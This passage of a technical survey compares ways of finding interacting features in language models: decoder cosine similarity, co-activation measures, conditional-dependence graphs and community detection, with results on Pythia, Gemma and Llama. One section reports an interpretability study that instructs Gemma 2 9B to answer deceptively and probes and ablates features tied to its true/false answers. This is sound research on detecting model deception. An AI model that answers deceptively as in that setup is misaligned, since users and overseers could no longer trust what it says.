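Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, measured how many strong effects the search would miss. They trained SAEs at three sites in Pythia-160M, a small open model: the residual stream after layer 7, the MLP output of layer 8 and the residual stream after layer 8. They then looked for triples of a state feature s from the first site, an update feature u from the second and a target feature t from the third.

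Testing every possible triple would take too much compute. On each token, Droste and colleagues kept the triples with the largest product of three numbers: the activity of s, the activity of u and the amount by which the MLP changed t. This left 199 million candidates from 20 million tokens, and removing those that occurred too rarely reduced the number to 262,735. They ranked these with an interaction score:

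score = [E(z_t | s, u) − E(z_t | s) − E(z_t | u) + E(z_t)] / sd(z_t)

Here E(z_t | s, u) is the average activity of t when s and u are both active, and sd is the standard deviation. The score is high when t is more active with both features active than their separate associations with t would predict. If t depends only on u, the four terms cancel and the score is zero.

To measure effects, they found tokens where s and u were both active, subtracted u's contribution from the MLP output, and encoded the resulting residual stream again. They expressed the change in t's activity in units of its standard deviation:

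A = (average z_t before − average z_t after) / sd(z_t)

A triple counted as strong if A was at least 2 in either direction. Of the 262,735 triples, 38,125 were strong, or 14.5%.

Decoder similarity would have missed most of the strong triples. The cosine between s and t and the cosine between u and t were both below 0.7 in 88.0% of them, and both below 0.4 in 62.1%.

Yet when the update and target directions were similar, the effect was usually strong. Whether the method looks good or bad depends on which of two quantities one measures:

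precision = strong triples selected / all triples selected

recall = strong triples selected / all strong triples

| Triples selected | Number | Strong | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update-target cosine of at least 0.7 | 3,211 | 2,254 | 70.2% | 5.9% |
| Update-target cosine of at least 0.5 | 5,855 | 3,876 | 66.2% | 10.2% |
| All tested triples | 262,735 | 38,125 | 14.5% | 100% |

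A triple with an update-target cosine of at least 0.7 was almost five times as likely to be strong as a triple picked at random, but only about one in seventeen strong triples met that threshold. Also accepting triples with a high cosine between s and t would raise recall to 12.0%. Decoder similarity is precise enough to give a researcher a few promising features to ablate, but its recall here was too low to support a claim that no other features are involved.

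Simple arithmetic explains how dissimilar features can have strong effects in this test. The model adds the MLP output directly to the residual stream, so removing u changes the encoder's score for t by

−z_u (e_t·d_u)

where z_u is the activity of u and e_t is the encoder direction of t. The decoder cosine includes neither of these. Suppose e_t has length 1. An update feature with activity 20 and a cosine of only 0.2 with e_t contributes 4 to the score, whereas one with activity 2 and a cosine of 0.8 contributes 1.6. Comparing u's decoder direction with t's encoder direction would fit this test better than comparing two decoder directions, and it would also need only the weights.

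The SAE's selection rule can magnify small changes. The SAEs in the Pythia experiment keep only the 100 highest-scoring features on each token, so a feature that falls just below the cutoff drops to zero. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* studied other SAEs of this type and found that in 74–89% of cases, zeroing one feature changed which features the next layer's SAE selected. So a strong effect on a target feature doesn't necessarily mean a large effect on the model's output.

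Droste and colleagues argue that many of the strong effects depend on the state feature s and the update feature u together. Their main ablation can't confirm this, because it removes only u and uses s to choose the tokens. A direct test would compare the effect of removing u on tokens where s is active and on tokens where it is inactive. They did find that ablating s changed u by at least two standard deviations in 91.9% of 4,096 highly ranked pairs, so state features often influence what the MLP writes. Decoder similarity has low recall whether or not the strong effects depend on both features.

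Recall was much better in a larger model, Gemma-3-4B. Droste and colleagues tested only the 30,000 of 231,198 triples with the highest interaction scores, and 12,139 of those were strong. Both cosines were below 0.7 in 53.6% of the strong triples and below 0.4 in 18.9%. The 30,000 triples with the highest update-target cosines included 68.2% of the strong ones. The 30,000 with the highest state-target cosines included 13.8%, hardly more than the 13% expected from a random selection.

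The Gemma figures cover only strong effects among the tested triples. The interaction score ranks a triple low if u alone determines t. Such triples probably often have similar update and target directions, so the untested triples may include more effects that the search would find. One pair of layers from each model isn't enough to tell whether the difference comes from the model, the layer, the SAEs or the choice of triples.

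### Starting from a probe

These experiments measured effects on other features, while Tiwari and colleagues tested whether decoder similarity finds features that affect a model's answers. They gave Gemma 2 9B factual statements, told it to be deceptive, and recorded whether it answered "True" or "False". A linear probe on the residual stream after layer 20 distinguished true statements from false ones almost perfectly.

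Tiwari and colleagues ranked the 16,384 features of an SAE by |w·d_j|, where w is the probe's direction and d_j is the decoder vector of feature j. They also ranked them by gradient sensitivity, the average size of the gradient of logit(True) − logit(False) with respect to each feature's activation. Only two features were in the top 16 of both rankings. They then ablated several sets of features and counted how often the model's answer changed.

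| What they ablated | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features ranked highly by both methods | 12.1% |
| The 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.8% |
| 16 random features | 0.7% |

Removing features aligned with the probe changed about ten times as many answers as removing random features, so alignment is informative. But removing features that also had high gradient sensitivity changed nearly twice as many answers as removing the most aligned features, even though it altered the activation vector less (by 5.7% of its length, compared with 13.9%). The most aligned features had a larger effect on the probe's output, which suggests they matter more to the probe than to the model's answer.

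Gradient sensitivity alone did no better than alignment. In a related comparison, the 16 features with the highest sensitivity changed 5.4% of answers, and the 16 most aligned changed 6.1%. Neither ranking accounts for how active the features are, so Tiwari and colleagues trained a set of weights to reproduce the probe's output from a small number of features, using each feature's activity multiplied by its alignment. The 16 features with the largest weights changed 17.6% of answers, almost as many as removing the whole direction.

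This set also changed the probe's output more than any other, so a large effect on the probe doesn't rule out a large effect on the answer. The weakness is choosing features by their decoder directions alone. The comparison didn't include attribution, a natural alternative.

The features influence the choice between "True" and "False", but they don't seem to control whether the model is honest. In a test on 800 statements, ablating the 16 features that both methods ranked highly changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and four the other way. Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, whereas removing a feature for deception should have raised it. The study covers one probe and one SAE, so the percentages may differ for other probes and SAEs.

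### Close matches that are never active

In a real model, nobody knows the true directions that an SAE should find. Bal avoided this problem with a toy network that compresses 32 inputs into 8 numbers and then reconstructs them. The network represented 22 of the inputs well and ignored the rest. Bal trained two SAEs on the compressed vectors, a good one that allowed 4 active features at a time and a deliberately weak one that allowed 13. For each of the 22 inputs, Bal found the SAE feature whose decoder direction had the highest absolute cosine similarity with the input's direction, then ablated that feature while only that input was present.

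In the weak SAE, 17 of the 22 matched features were causally inert. They were never active when their input was present, so ablating them had no effect. In the good SAE, 2 of the 22 were inert. Bal's abstract describes the 17 as having passed a standard cosine threshold of 0.90, but only one had, at 0.92. The high count of inert features in the weak SAE mainly shows that the nearest feature in a poor dictionary may not be a good match.

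A second run gives better evidence about close matches. Bal retrained both SAEs with a fully reproducible procedure, and this time 18 matches in the weak SAE passed the threshold. Three of them were inert, with cosines between 0.986 and 0.9995. The good SAE again had two inert matches out of 22, both with cosines above 0.999.

This happened because the toy network represents some pairs of inputs as opposite directions along the same line, and the SAE learned a single feature for each of these lines. That feature is active for one input of the pair but never for the other, because the encoder sets negative values to zero. Bal ignored the sign of the cosine, so both inputs appeared to have an almost perfect match.

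Such a feature can still be useful for steering. In the good SAE, adding a negative multiple of its decoder direction raised the output for the unmatched input at least 200 times as much as it changed the other outputs on average.

Keeping the sign of the cosine would expose these false matches. A more general check is to run the encoder on prompts that show the behaviour and discard any neighbour that is never active on them. This takes far less compute than a set of ablations. Bal also applied this check to GPT-2 small, with a lower threshold of 0.5. Only 7 of the 83 concepts had a match that close, and one of those seven features was never active on prompts about its concept. Seven matches are too few to estimate how common the problem is in real models.

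## Grouping features that are active together

Grouping features by co-activation relies on recorded activity, so it avoids selecting features that have the right decoder direction but are never active when the behaviour occurs. The features in a group can come from different layers and have dissimilar decoder directions. In the most successful experiment, groups of co-active features redirected a small model's answers about countries at least 90% of the time. But the researchers had used ablation to choose among the groups, and co-activation alone is a poor predictor of which features affect one another or the output.

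### Measuring co-activation

The simplest measure is the joint count n_ij, the number of tokens on which features i and j are both active. It favours features that are active often. Suppose that features A and B are each active on 100,000 of a million tokens, and that they coincide on 10,000. If they were independent, we would expect

n_i n_j / N = 100,000 × 100,000 / 1,000,000 = 10,000

so they coincide exactly as often as chance predicts. Features C and D are each active on 1,000 tokens and coincide on 800, where chance predicts 1. The joint count still ranks A and B far above C and D.

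Jaccard overlap corrects for this by dividing the joint count by the number of tokens on which at least one of the two features is active:

J = n_ij / (n_i + n_j − n_ij)

The measure is 0.05 for A and B and 0.67 for C and D. In 2024, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom studied co-active SAE features in GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. They chose this measure because a few features are active on very many tokens.

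Jaccard overlap is low when one feature is much more general than the other. If a feature for cities is active on 10,000 tokens and a feature for Paris is active only on 100 of those tokens, J is only 0.01. One-sided ratios still show the connection. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (Balcells, Lerner and colleagues, 2024) uses two such ratios for features in neighbouring layers. "Necessity" is the share of the later feature's active tokens on which the earlier one is also active, and "sufficiency" is the share of the earlier feature's active tokens on which the later one is active. In GPT-2 small, a layer-2 feature for Estonia had a necessity of at least 0.999 with two layer-1 features, one for the Baltic region and one for place names. Despite their names, these ratios only describe recorded activations, so a high value does not establish that removing the earlier feature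 would stop the later one from activating.

All these counts ignore how strongly a feature is active, and the researcher has to decide when a feature is active enough to include. Balcells and colleagues set the cutoff at 20% of each feature's highest activity. The Pearson correlation r_ij between the activities of features i and j needs no cutoff, and it corrects for differences in the features' average activity and scale. If every activity is recorded as 0 or 1, it equals the phi coefficient, which is 0 for A and B and 0.80 for C and D. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) compared five count-based measures in *The Geometry of Concepts* and found that groups formed with the phi coefficient agreed best with the features' decoder directions.

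Partial correlation measures whether two features still correlate when other features are held constant. With one other feature, k, it is

r_ij·k = (r_ij − r_ik r_jk) / √[(1 − r_ik²)(1 − r_jk²)]

Suppose two features each correlate at 0.8 with a feature for computer code and at 0.64 with each other. The numerator of their partial correlation, controlling for the code feature, is 0.64 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0, so the code feature accounts for their whole correlation. Partial correlation corrects for indirect connections, but only those that run through features included in the calculation.

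### How co-activation misleads

Two features can be active together because something else activates both. This is always at least part of the explanation for features from the same SAE on the same token, because the encoder computes them from the same activation vector and neither can have activated the other.

Features are often active together because they depend on the same topic, and this effect grows with the length of text over which the researcher counts. Suppose half of the text is code and half is English prose, and two features are each active on 1% of code tokens, independently of each other, and never in English prose. Their phi coefficient is about 0.005 if the researcher counts token by token, but about 0.86 if the researcher counts in blocks of 256 tokens, because each feature is active at least once in 92% of code blocks and in no English blocks.

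Li and colleagues used blocks of this length on 50,000 documents to group the features of one Gemma 2 2B SAE. When they asked for two groups, they got one for code and mathematics and one for English. When they asked for three, the English group split into one for short messages and dialogue and one for long scientific papers. Groups this broad correspond to kinds of document, so they would be little help in finding the features that make the model close a bracket.

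*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) provides more direct evidence that the subject of a text affects which features are active together. It compares new documents that continue the previous document's subject with ones that change it. A feature's usual partners were more active when the subject continued, while random features matched to it showed no difference. Counting shared activity by token and comparing only texts on the same subject both reduce the subject's influence on the groups.

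Features that are active on almost every token cause a different error. A graph built from Jaccard overlap can connect them to many unrelated features, because Jaccard overlap doesn't fully correct for chance. Two independent features have an overlap of 0.33 if each is active on half of all tokens, but only 0.005 if each is active on 1%. The token that marks the start of a text has a similar effect because it activates many features at once, and Clarke and colleagues had to exclude such tokens in Gemma 2 2B.

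Researchers often discard very common features, but this can remove some that matter. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied features active on more than 10% of tokens. Some track the position in a sentence, and others promote words with a particular first letter. Ablating one pair lowered the entropy of the model's output, making the model more certain of the next token.

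Many of these common features come in pairs with nearly opposite encoder and decoder directions, so when one is strongly active the other usually is not. Grouping features by co-activation would therefore tend to put the two in different groups, even though they describe the same line in the model's activation space.

Very rare features are also unreliable. Balcells and colleagues warn that a correlation may be spurious if two features coincide on fewer than about ten tokens. In 2 million tokens of text, at least 96% of the feature pairs between two neighbouring layers of GPT-2 small coincided ten times or fewer, and in 10 million tokens the share was still 86%. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026), which studies SAEs for images, drops any feature that is active on fewer than 20 of 500,000 samples.

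Short prompts can produce perfect correlations between unrelated features. Suppose a prompt has 40 tokens and two features are active only on the word "China", with activities of 3 and 12. The second feature's activity is four times the first's on every token, including those where both are zero, so their correlation is 1 even if one represents the country and the other porcelain. The same holds for any two features active only on the same single token. Separating the country and porcelain features would require more prompts, including some about porcelain.

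### Steering with co-active features

The best evidence that co-activation can identify useful groups of features comes from Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*. They gave Gemma 2 2B three tasks in which it had to apply a relation to a concept. The first was to name the capital, currency or language of one of ten countries. The second was to translate one of eleven English words into Spanish, French or German. The third was to transform one of eight verbs, for example by giving its past tense or first letter. The model answered every question correctly.

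They built a separate graph for each prompt, which consisted of three solved examples and an unfinished sentence such as one about the capital of China. The procedure has five steps:

1. In every layer, keep each SAE feature that is among the five most active on at least one token of the prompt.
2. Connect two features in neighbouring layers if their activities correlate above 0.9 across the prompt's tokens.
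3. Remove features that are active on more than 1% of tokens in a large body of text, and any feature left without a connection.
4. Split the graph into connected components, which are sets of features joined by an unbroken chain of edges.
5. Set all the features in a component to zero, and measure how much the probabilities for the next token change.

The last step uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart.

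Because the correlations come from a single prompt, any two features in neighbouring layers that are active only on the word "China" receive an edge, whatever they represent. This may be one reason why the procedure finds groups specific to a country, since the country appears only once in the prompt.

Deng and colleagues tested the groups by steering the model's answers to reworded versions of the questions. They set the group for the prompt's concept or relation to zero and amplified the group for a different one. When they asked for China's main language with the China group set to zero and the Nigeria group amplified, the model gave "English" a probability of 71%. They counted steering as successful if the model gave the right answer for the new concept, the new relation, or both. The table gives the average success rates in percent.

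| Task | New concept | New relation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 96 | 93 | 90 |
| Translation | 75 | 98 | 64 |
| Verbs | 48 | 23 | 19 |

The results for countries were also strong in the larger Gemma 2 9B, with success rates of 93%, 97% and 92%. The results for verbs were weak overall but varied widely between relations. Steering towards the first letter worked 81% of the time, while steering towards a synonym, an antonym or the past tense never worked. Deng and colleagues suggest that attention heads may carry such relations better than a fixed group of features. There is also no single correct synonym for a verb, and the words that the group would need to promote depend on the verb.

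### What the steering results support

After building the graph, Deng and colleagues still had to choose which components to use as the groups in these tests. They first tried using the automatic descriptions of the components' features, but these were unreliable. For example, none of the descriptions in the components from prompts about Spain mentioned Spain. For country facts, they then ablated the components and selected those that changed the model's predictions in the expected way. The model originally gave "Beijing" a probability of 97% as the capital, but after they ablated the chosen China group, the most likely answer was "Madrid", at 39%. In the other two tasks, no single component was enough, so they combined several that had large effects.

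They then made the groups for countries and translation more general by keeping only the features that recurred across prompts. For instance, the China group contains the features shared by the components from the prompts about China's capital, currency and language. This partly addresses the short-prompt problem, because features that are active together by chance in one prompt are less likely to be so in the others. For verbs, they kept a separate group for each combination of verb and relation because this gave the best steering.

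Deng and colleagues also chose the steering strengths using the tests themselves, trying a range for each task and reporting the one with the highest success rate. For steering between countries, success was 96% at the chosen strength, 87% at half that strength and 54% at double. The figures in the table therefore show how well the groups work under favourable settings, and they might be lower on new questions.

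The study is good evidence that co-activation can be used to find candidate components, but not that it measures their effect on the output. Typically only two or three components per prompt changed the output much more than the others did. Every edge in every component had passed the same correlation threshold of 0.9, so the researchers could not have used the correlations to decide which components to choose.

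In tests by Deng and colleagues, steering with a group of features succeeded more often than steering with a single feature, though a single feature was usually enough. For each country and each relation, they found the one feature whose ablation changed the output most, and steered with that feature alone. On country facts this succeeded 83% of the time for concepts, 83% for relations and 75% for both, compared with 96%, 93% and 90% for the full groups. These results don't show that co-activation is the best way to form a group, which would require a comparison with groups of the same size chosen by attribution or by individual ablation effects.

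Deng and colleagues also checked whether ablating a group damages other answers. The table gives the model's accuracy after ablation, which was 100% before. Where the ablated group and the questions came from the same task, they left out questions whose answers the ablation was meant to change.

| Task of the ablated groups | Country facts | Translation | Verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 100 | 93 | 100 |
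| Translation | 100 | 83 | 100 |
| Verbs | 73 | 64 | 63 |

The groups for countries and translation are fairly specific, but the verb groups are not, since ablating them lowered accuracy on country facts by 27 points. Some of the failures in steering verbs may therefore come from general damage to the model, which often produced unintelligible text in these cases. The accuracy test would also miss smaller losses, because the model can become less certain of an answer and still get it right.

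Two details of the method make the results harder to interpret. During interventions, Deng and colleagues replaced the model's activations with the SAE's output and did not add back the reconstruction error, so part of a measured change may come from the missing error. They also discarded common features at the start. In preliminary tests, ablating these features made the output incoherent, which indicates that they are necessary for coherent output but does not show whether they contribute to these particular answers.

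The method worked much less well with transcoders, which are networks that learn to predict an MLP block's output from its input. Deng and colleagues lowered the correlation threshold to 0.7 and tried to steer the model between translation languages, but succeeded only 27% of the time. On some prompts they could ablate nearly all the most active transcoder features without changing the model's answer. They suspect that some of the relevant information was in activity that the transcoders failed to reconstruct.

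### Correlation and measured effects between layers

In 2024, Balcells and colleagues compared co-activation with interventions in one of the first attempts to connect SAE features across all layers of a model. They recorded feature activity in GPT-2 small on 10 million tokens and computed Pearson correlation, Jaccard overlap, necessity and sufficiency for more than 6 billion pairs of features in neighbouring layers.

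Many of the highest correlations came from features that reappear in successive layers. A feature for panic and anxiety in the first layer had a close counterpart in each of the next five, with correlations of 0.96 or more at every step, probably because the residual stream carries the same vector forward. Such correlations probably do reflect cause and effect, but the later features add little information about how the model uses the vector.

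To check the measures, the researchers sampled pairs of features across the whole range of similarity. For each pair, they ablated the earlier feature, added back the reconstruction error, and recorded the average change in the later feature. On all four measures, the effect tended to be larger for more similar pairs, but the relationship was weak, and weakest for Jaccard overlap. Because the test measured only changes in another feature's activity, it is even weaker evidence about the model's answers.

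Balcells and colleagues removed only one feature at a time, so their ablations could also have missed real causes. Some pairs with high correlations and small effects could therefore be cases of redundancy.

The Pythia-160M experiment by Droste and colleagues had a similar result. They selected their triples partly by joint activity, but only about one in seven had a strong effect.

### What co-active groups reveal and what they miss

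Co-activation can help to interpret features even when nobody has measured their effects. Clarke and colleagues connected features whose Jaccard overlap exceeded a threshold, and raised the threshold until no group had more than 200 members, which left most features ungrouped. Larger SAEs had smaller groups and less frequent co-activation, so grouping matters most for small SAEs.

One group of features in Gemma 2 2B was active on the word "of" in phrases about quantity. It included a feature for "some of" and another for "all of". Both were active on "most of", and their relative strength varied with the quantity described. The "some of" feature was stronger in "many of", and the "all of" feature was stronger in "almost all of". A researcher who looked at the two features separately could easily miss how the model represents the quantities in between.

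Another group, in the first layer of GPT-2 small, contained a feature for each day of the week and an extra one that looked like a second feature for Tuesday. The extra feature, in combination with the others, marked the name of a day with no space before it. Clarke and colleagues found these patterns by examining the text that activates the features. They did not ablate the groups, so it is unknown whether the model uses the combinations this way.

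Grouping features that are active together can also miss features with related functions. In Gemma 2 2B, Clarke and colleagues found a group for the number words from "two" to "ten". The feature for "one" was missing because it was rarely active at the same time as the others, although its decoder direction was closer to a probe for number words than theirs were. Decoder similarity would have found this feature, so the two methods can supplement each other.

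Grouping features that are active together will probably also miss backup features, which become active only after the main features have failed. Recordings of the intact model won't show their role, so finding them requires recording activity again after an ablation.

### Conditional-dependence graphs

A graph of ordinary correlations contains many indirect connections. If one feature correlates with a second and the second with a third, the first and third often correlate too. A conditional-dependence graph keeps an edge only if two features still depend on each other when all the others are held constant. *An integrated method for clustering and association network inference* (2025) gives the general formula for partial correlation, where Ω is the inverse of the covariance matrix:

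ρ_ij = −Ω_ij / √(Ω_ii Ω_jj)

An entry of zero in Ω means that the two features have no linear relationship beyond what the others explain.

Estimating Ω is difficult for a large SAE. A dictionary of 16,384 features has about 134 million pairs, and the covariance matrix has no inverse if there are fewer tokens than features. *Introduction to correlation networks* (2023) describes two common solutions. The graphical lasso estimates the whole matrix with a penalty that sets most entries to zero. Neighbourhood selection, in its usual form, predicts each feature's activity from the others with a similar penalty and keeps the few that improve the prediction.

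The usual interpretation of these graphs assumes that activity follows a normal distribution. SAE feature activity is far from normal because it is zero on most tokens, so the result is only an approximation. One can check the edges by repeating the calculation on new samples of text and on data with each feature's activity shuffled across tokens. Edges that recur in the real data but not in the shuffled data are unlikely to be noise, though they could still come from a topic that no feature in the graph represents. The edges also have no direction, so they cannot show which feature influences the other.

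Holding other features constant can also remove connections that matter. Suppose that features a and b are near-duplicates with a correlation of 0.95, and each correlates at 0.8 with feature c. With b held constant, the correlation between a and c falls to

(0.8 − 0.95 × 0.8) / √[(1 − 0.95²)(1 − 0.8²)] ≈ 0.21

A penalty may then remove the edge between a and c, even if a contributes as much to c as b does. Since SAEs often split a concept across several features, it makes sense to merge near-duplicates before building the graph.

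The opposite error occurs when two independent features, a and b, both activate a later feature t. Suppose t = a + b + noise, where all three terms have the same variance. Features a and b are uncorrelated, but their partial correlation given t is −0.5. If t is high and a is low, b is probably high, so holding t constant creates a relationship between a and b. The graph then has an edge between two features that don't influence each other. Leaving later layers out of the calculation avoids this error.

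## Finding communities in a feature graph

Deng and colleagues divided their graphs into connected components, but in a large graph a single stray edge can join two unrelated groups. Community detection tolerates some stray edges because it finds groups with many strong edges inside them and few between them. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) used it to group neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, and the groups partly explained the model's predictions on 10.3% of new prompts. Drawing edges between neurons with high attribution on the same prompts worked much better than drawing them between neurons that were highly active on the same prompts.

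### Modularity

Community detection needs a score for comparing possible divisions of a graph. Newman and Girvan introduced the best-known one, modularity, in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*. It compares the number of edges inside each community with the number one would expect if every node kept its number of edges but connected to other nodes at random:

Q = Σ_c [e_c / m − γ (K_c / 2m)²]

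Here e_c is the number of edges inside community c, K_c is the sum of its nodes' edge counts, and m is the number of edges in the whole graph. The resolution parameter γ is usually 1, and higher values produce more, smaller communities. If the edges have weights, total weights replace the counts.

The weakness of modularity is that the expected number depends on m, the size of the whole graph. According to *Resolution limit in community detection*, modularity can fail to separate small groups even when every node in a group connects to every other and only single edges link the groups. Traag, Van Dooren and Nesterov (2011), in *Narrow scope for resolution-limit-free community detection*, give the condition for a ring of q such groups with n nodes each. Modularity merges neighbouring groups when

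γ < q / [n(n − 1) + 2]

For groups of four nodes and γ = 1, this happens once the ring has more than 14 groups, even though the groups and the edges between them stay the same. Feature graphs can have hundreds of thousands of nodes, so modularity may merge the small groups that a researcher wants to find. *Community detection in graphs* (2009) notes that a few false edges between two small groups can also be enough to merge them.

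### The Constant Potts Model

Traag, Van Dooren and Nesterov proposed a simpler score, the Constant Potts Model, which charges a fixed price γ for every pair of nodes in the same community:

H = Σ_c [w_c − γ n_c(n_c − 1)/2]

Here w_c is the total edge weight inside community c, n_c is its number of nodes, and n_c(n_c − 1)/2 is the number of possible node pairs. The best division is the one with the highest H.

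Suppose a graph has two groups of four nodes. Within each group, every pair has an edge of weight 10, and one further edge of weight 10 joins the groups. Each group has 6 pairs and an internal weight of 60, while the two together have 28 pairs and a weight of 130. The scores are

two communities: 2 × (60 − 6γ) = 120 − 12γ

one community: 130 − 28γ

Merging the groups adds 10 to the weight but adds 16 pairs, so it raises the score only if γ is below 10/16 = 0.625. Above that value, the two groups stay separate. Once γ exceeds 10, the best division puts every node on its own. Adding more nodes elsewhere in the graph doesn't change the comparison.

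Likewise, merging any two groups raises the score if the average weight over all pairs of nodes between them, counting a missing edge as zero, is greater than γ.

A suitable γ therefore depends on the units of the edge weights, so a value that works in one study may not suit another. If every weight in the example were 100 instead of 10, the groups would merge below 6.25. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) uses γ = 0.001 for a graph of correlations, which cannot exceed 1. Shilov and colleagues use values from 32 to 1,024 for edge weights that have no upper limit.

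### The Leiden algorithm

Comparing every possible division is impractical even for small graphs. Eight nodes can be divided in 4,140 ways, and twenty in more than 50 trillion. Researchers therefore use algorithms that start with each node in its own community and improve the division step by step.

The Louvain algorithm moves single nodes between communities for as long as this raises the score. It then treats each community as one node and repeats the process on the smaller graph. But if a node that moves away was the only connection between two parts of its old community, the algorithm can leave those parts together even though no edge joins them any more. *From Louvain to Leiden* (Traag, Waltman and van Eck, 2018) reports that in tests, up to 25% of Louvain's communities were badly connected and up to 16% were disconnected.

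Their Leiden algorithm adds a step that can split a community before it becomes a single node:

1. Move single nodes to the communities that raise the score most, until no move helps.
2. Inside each community, start again from single nodes and merge only those that are well connected to the rest of the community. This may leave several smaller groups.
3. Treat each of these smaller groups as one node and repeat.

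Every community the algorithm returns is connected. In step 2, the algorithm chooses at random among the merges that raise the score, favouring larger improvements, so two runs on the same graph can give different communities. It makes sense to repeat the run and check which communities recur.

A high score doesn't establish that a community has a function in the model. As *Statistical Mechanics of Community Detection* points out, every clustering procedure finds clusters even in random data.

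### Correcting for popular features

Common features often occur together by chance, so communities built from raw joint counts would mostly consist of common features. Comparing each count with the number expected by chance corrects for this. *Statistically validated networks in bipartite complex systems* (2010) does this with the hypergeometric distribution, which gives the probability that two random selections from the same list share a given number of items.

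Let features i and j be present in n_i and n_j of N prompts, and let n_ij be the number of prompts that contain both. "Present" can mean active or high in attribution. Under this distribution, the expected number of meetings E and its variance V are

E = n_i n_j / N

V = n_i n_j (N − n_i)(N − n_j) / [N²(N − 1)]

The z-score is the number of standard deviations by which the real count exceeds the expected one:

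z = (n_ij − E) / √V

The table gives two examples with 10,000 prompts.

| Prompts containing each feature | Expected meetings | Actual meetings | Standard deviation | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 400 | 420 | 16 | 1.25 |
| 20 | 0.04 | 10 | 0.2 | 50 |

The common features occur together 420 times and the rare ones only 10 times, but 420 is hardly more than expected by chance, while 10 is far more.

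With very rare features, though, a coincidence can produce a high z-score. If the two rare features co-occur only twice, z is already 9.8. Fewer than one in a thousand such pairs would co-occur twice by chance, but 100,000 rare features form 5 billion pairs, so chance would produce several million false edges. A graph therefore needs a minimum co-occurrence count as well as a minimum z-score.

The z-score also grows with the number of prompts. If the common features kept the same rates over 10 million prompts, they would occur together 420,000 times instead of the expected 400,000, and z would rise from 1.25 to about 40. The evidence for the relationship would be stronger, but the relationship would be just as weak. Two features that each appear in 20 of the 10 million prompts would reach a z-score of about 1,600 if they occurred together in 10. Shilov and colleagues need such large values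 of γ because z-scores can grow this large.

All these figures treat the prompts as independent and interchangeable. *How null-model constraints affect statistical validation in projected bipartite networks* (2026) points out that the hypergeometric calculation ignores differences among the items that two nodes can share, which here are prompts. Suppose half the prompts are long, and every feature is ten times as likely to appear in a long prompt as in a short one. Two unrelated features, each present in 2,000 of 10,000 prompts, would then appear together in about 668 prompts, and z would be about 17.

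### Communities of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B

Shilov and colleagues avoid most of this last problem by taking the same number of neurons from every prompt. They used 10 million prompts of educational web pages, Wikipedia articles and mathematical text, plus about half a million chosen for particular behaviours. At the last token of each prompt, they scored every MLP neuron by the size of its attribution:

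score = |h × ∂ log p(ŷ) / ∂h|

Here h is the neuron's activity and ŷ is the model's most likely next token. The score ignores the sign of the attribution, so a community can include neurons that oppose the prediction as well as ones that support it.

As a check, they applied the score to arithmetic questions for which earlier research had identified the relevant neurons in layer 18. The 40 highest-scoring neurons in that layer included 17 of the 28 known neurons for addition and 14 of the 15 for counting weekdays.

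To build the graph, they kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each of the first 30 layers, which gives 150 neurons per prompt. They drew an edge between two neurons if both were selected on at least five prompts and their z-score was at least 8, and used the z-score as the edge's weight. They then ran the Leiden algorithm with the Constant Potts Model at six values of γ, pooled the communities, and kept those with at most 128 neurons. They also removed 17 "always on" neurons, which ranked in the top five of their layer on more than 20% of prompts.

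They tested the communities on another 10 million prompts, or about 8.9 million after removing duplicates. For a community and a set of layers it spans, they set neurons to zero at the last token and measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new and original next-token probabilities.

| Test | Neurons set to zero in the chosen layers | Required divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Community necessity | The community | At least 0.7 |
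| Layer necessity | All except the always-on neurons | At least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | All except the community and the always-on neurons | At most 0.2 |

If the model had been certain of one word, a divergence of 0.7 would mean that the word's probability had fallen to about 50%, and a divergence of 0.2 would mean about 82%. The layer test is needed because any community would look sufficient in a layer whose neurons contribute nothing to a prediction. One could remove nearly all of those neurons without changing the prediction.

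A community explained a prompt if it passed all three tests on the same set of layers. At least one community passed for at least one layer on 10.3% of the prompts, for at least four layers on 8.7%, and for at least twelve on 3.3%. Communities of at most 16 neurons were enough to explain at least one layer on about 6.7% of prompts. The table gives some examples.

| Function | Neurons | End of prompt | Top prediction | After ablation |
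|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose "is" or "are" | 9 | "put into five envelopes so that there" | are | is |
| Multiply | 42 | "799 = 17 x" | 47 | 43 |
| Choose the ending of an ordinal | 21 | "Last updated date: 22" | nd | th |
| Complete "each other" | 6 | "farmers often come together to help" | each | their |

The community explains only what the MLP neurons in the chosen layers contribute at the last token, because the attention heads and all the other layers stay active during the sufficiency test. For "2 + 5 =", neurons that process the 2 and the 5 at their own positions would not appear in the graph.

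Shilov and colleagues also tried only zero ablation, which for neurons can be a larger edit than removing their signal.

Most of the explained behaviours concern small choices of wording. Shilov and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra classify the 5,281 communities that explained at least ten prompts at γ = 256. Common phrases accounted for 42.3% of these communities and 31.3% of the prompts that the communities explained. Grammar accounted for 2.9% of the communities but 15.3% of the prompts, because a rule such as subject–verb agreement applies so often. Retrieval and computation accounted for 2.9% of the prompts. A researcher studying refusals or deception can't assume that a similar community exists for that behaviour.

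The absence of a community also does not prove that a behaviour depends on many neurons. The prompts may contain too few examples, attribution may miss the neurons, or the Leiden algorithm may separate them. The algorithm assigns each neuron to only one community, so a neuron involved in both addition and multiplication must be left out of one of their communities. Pooling results from six values of γ gives the neuron several chances to appear in both, but each run still assigns it to only one.

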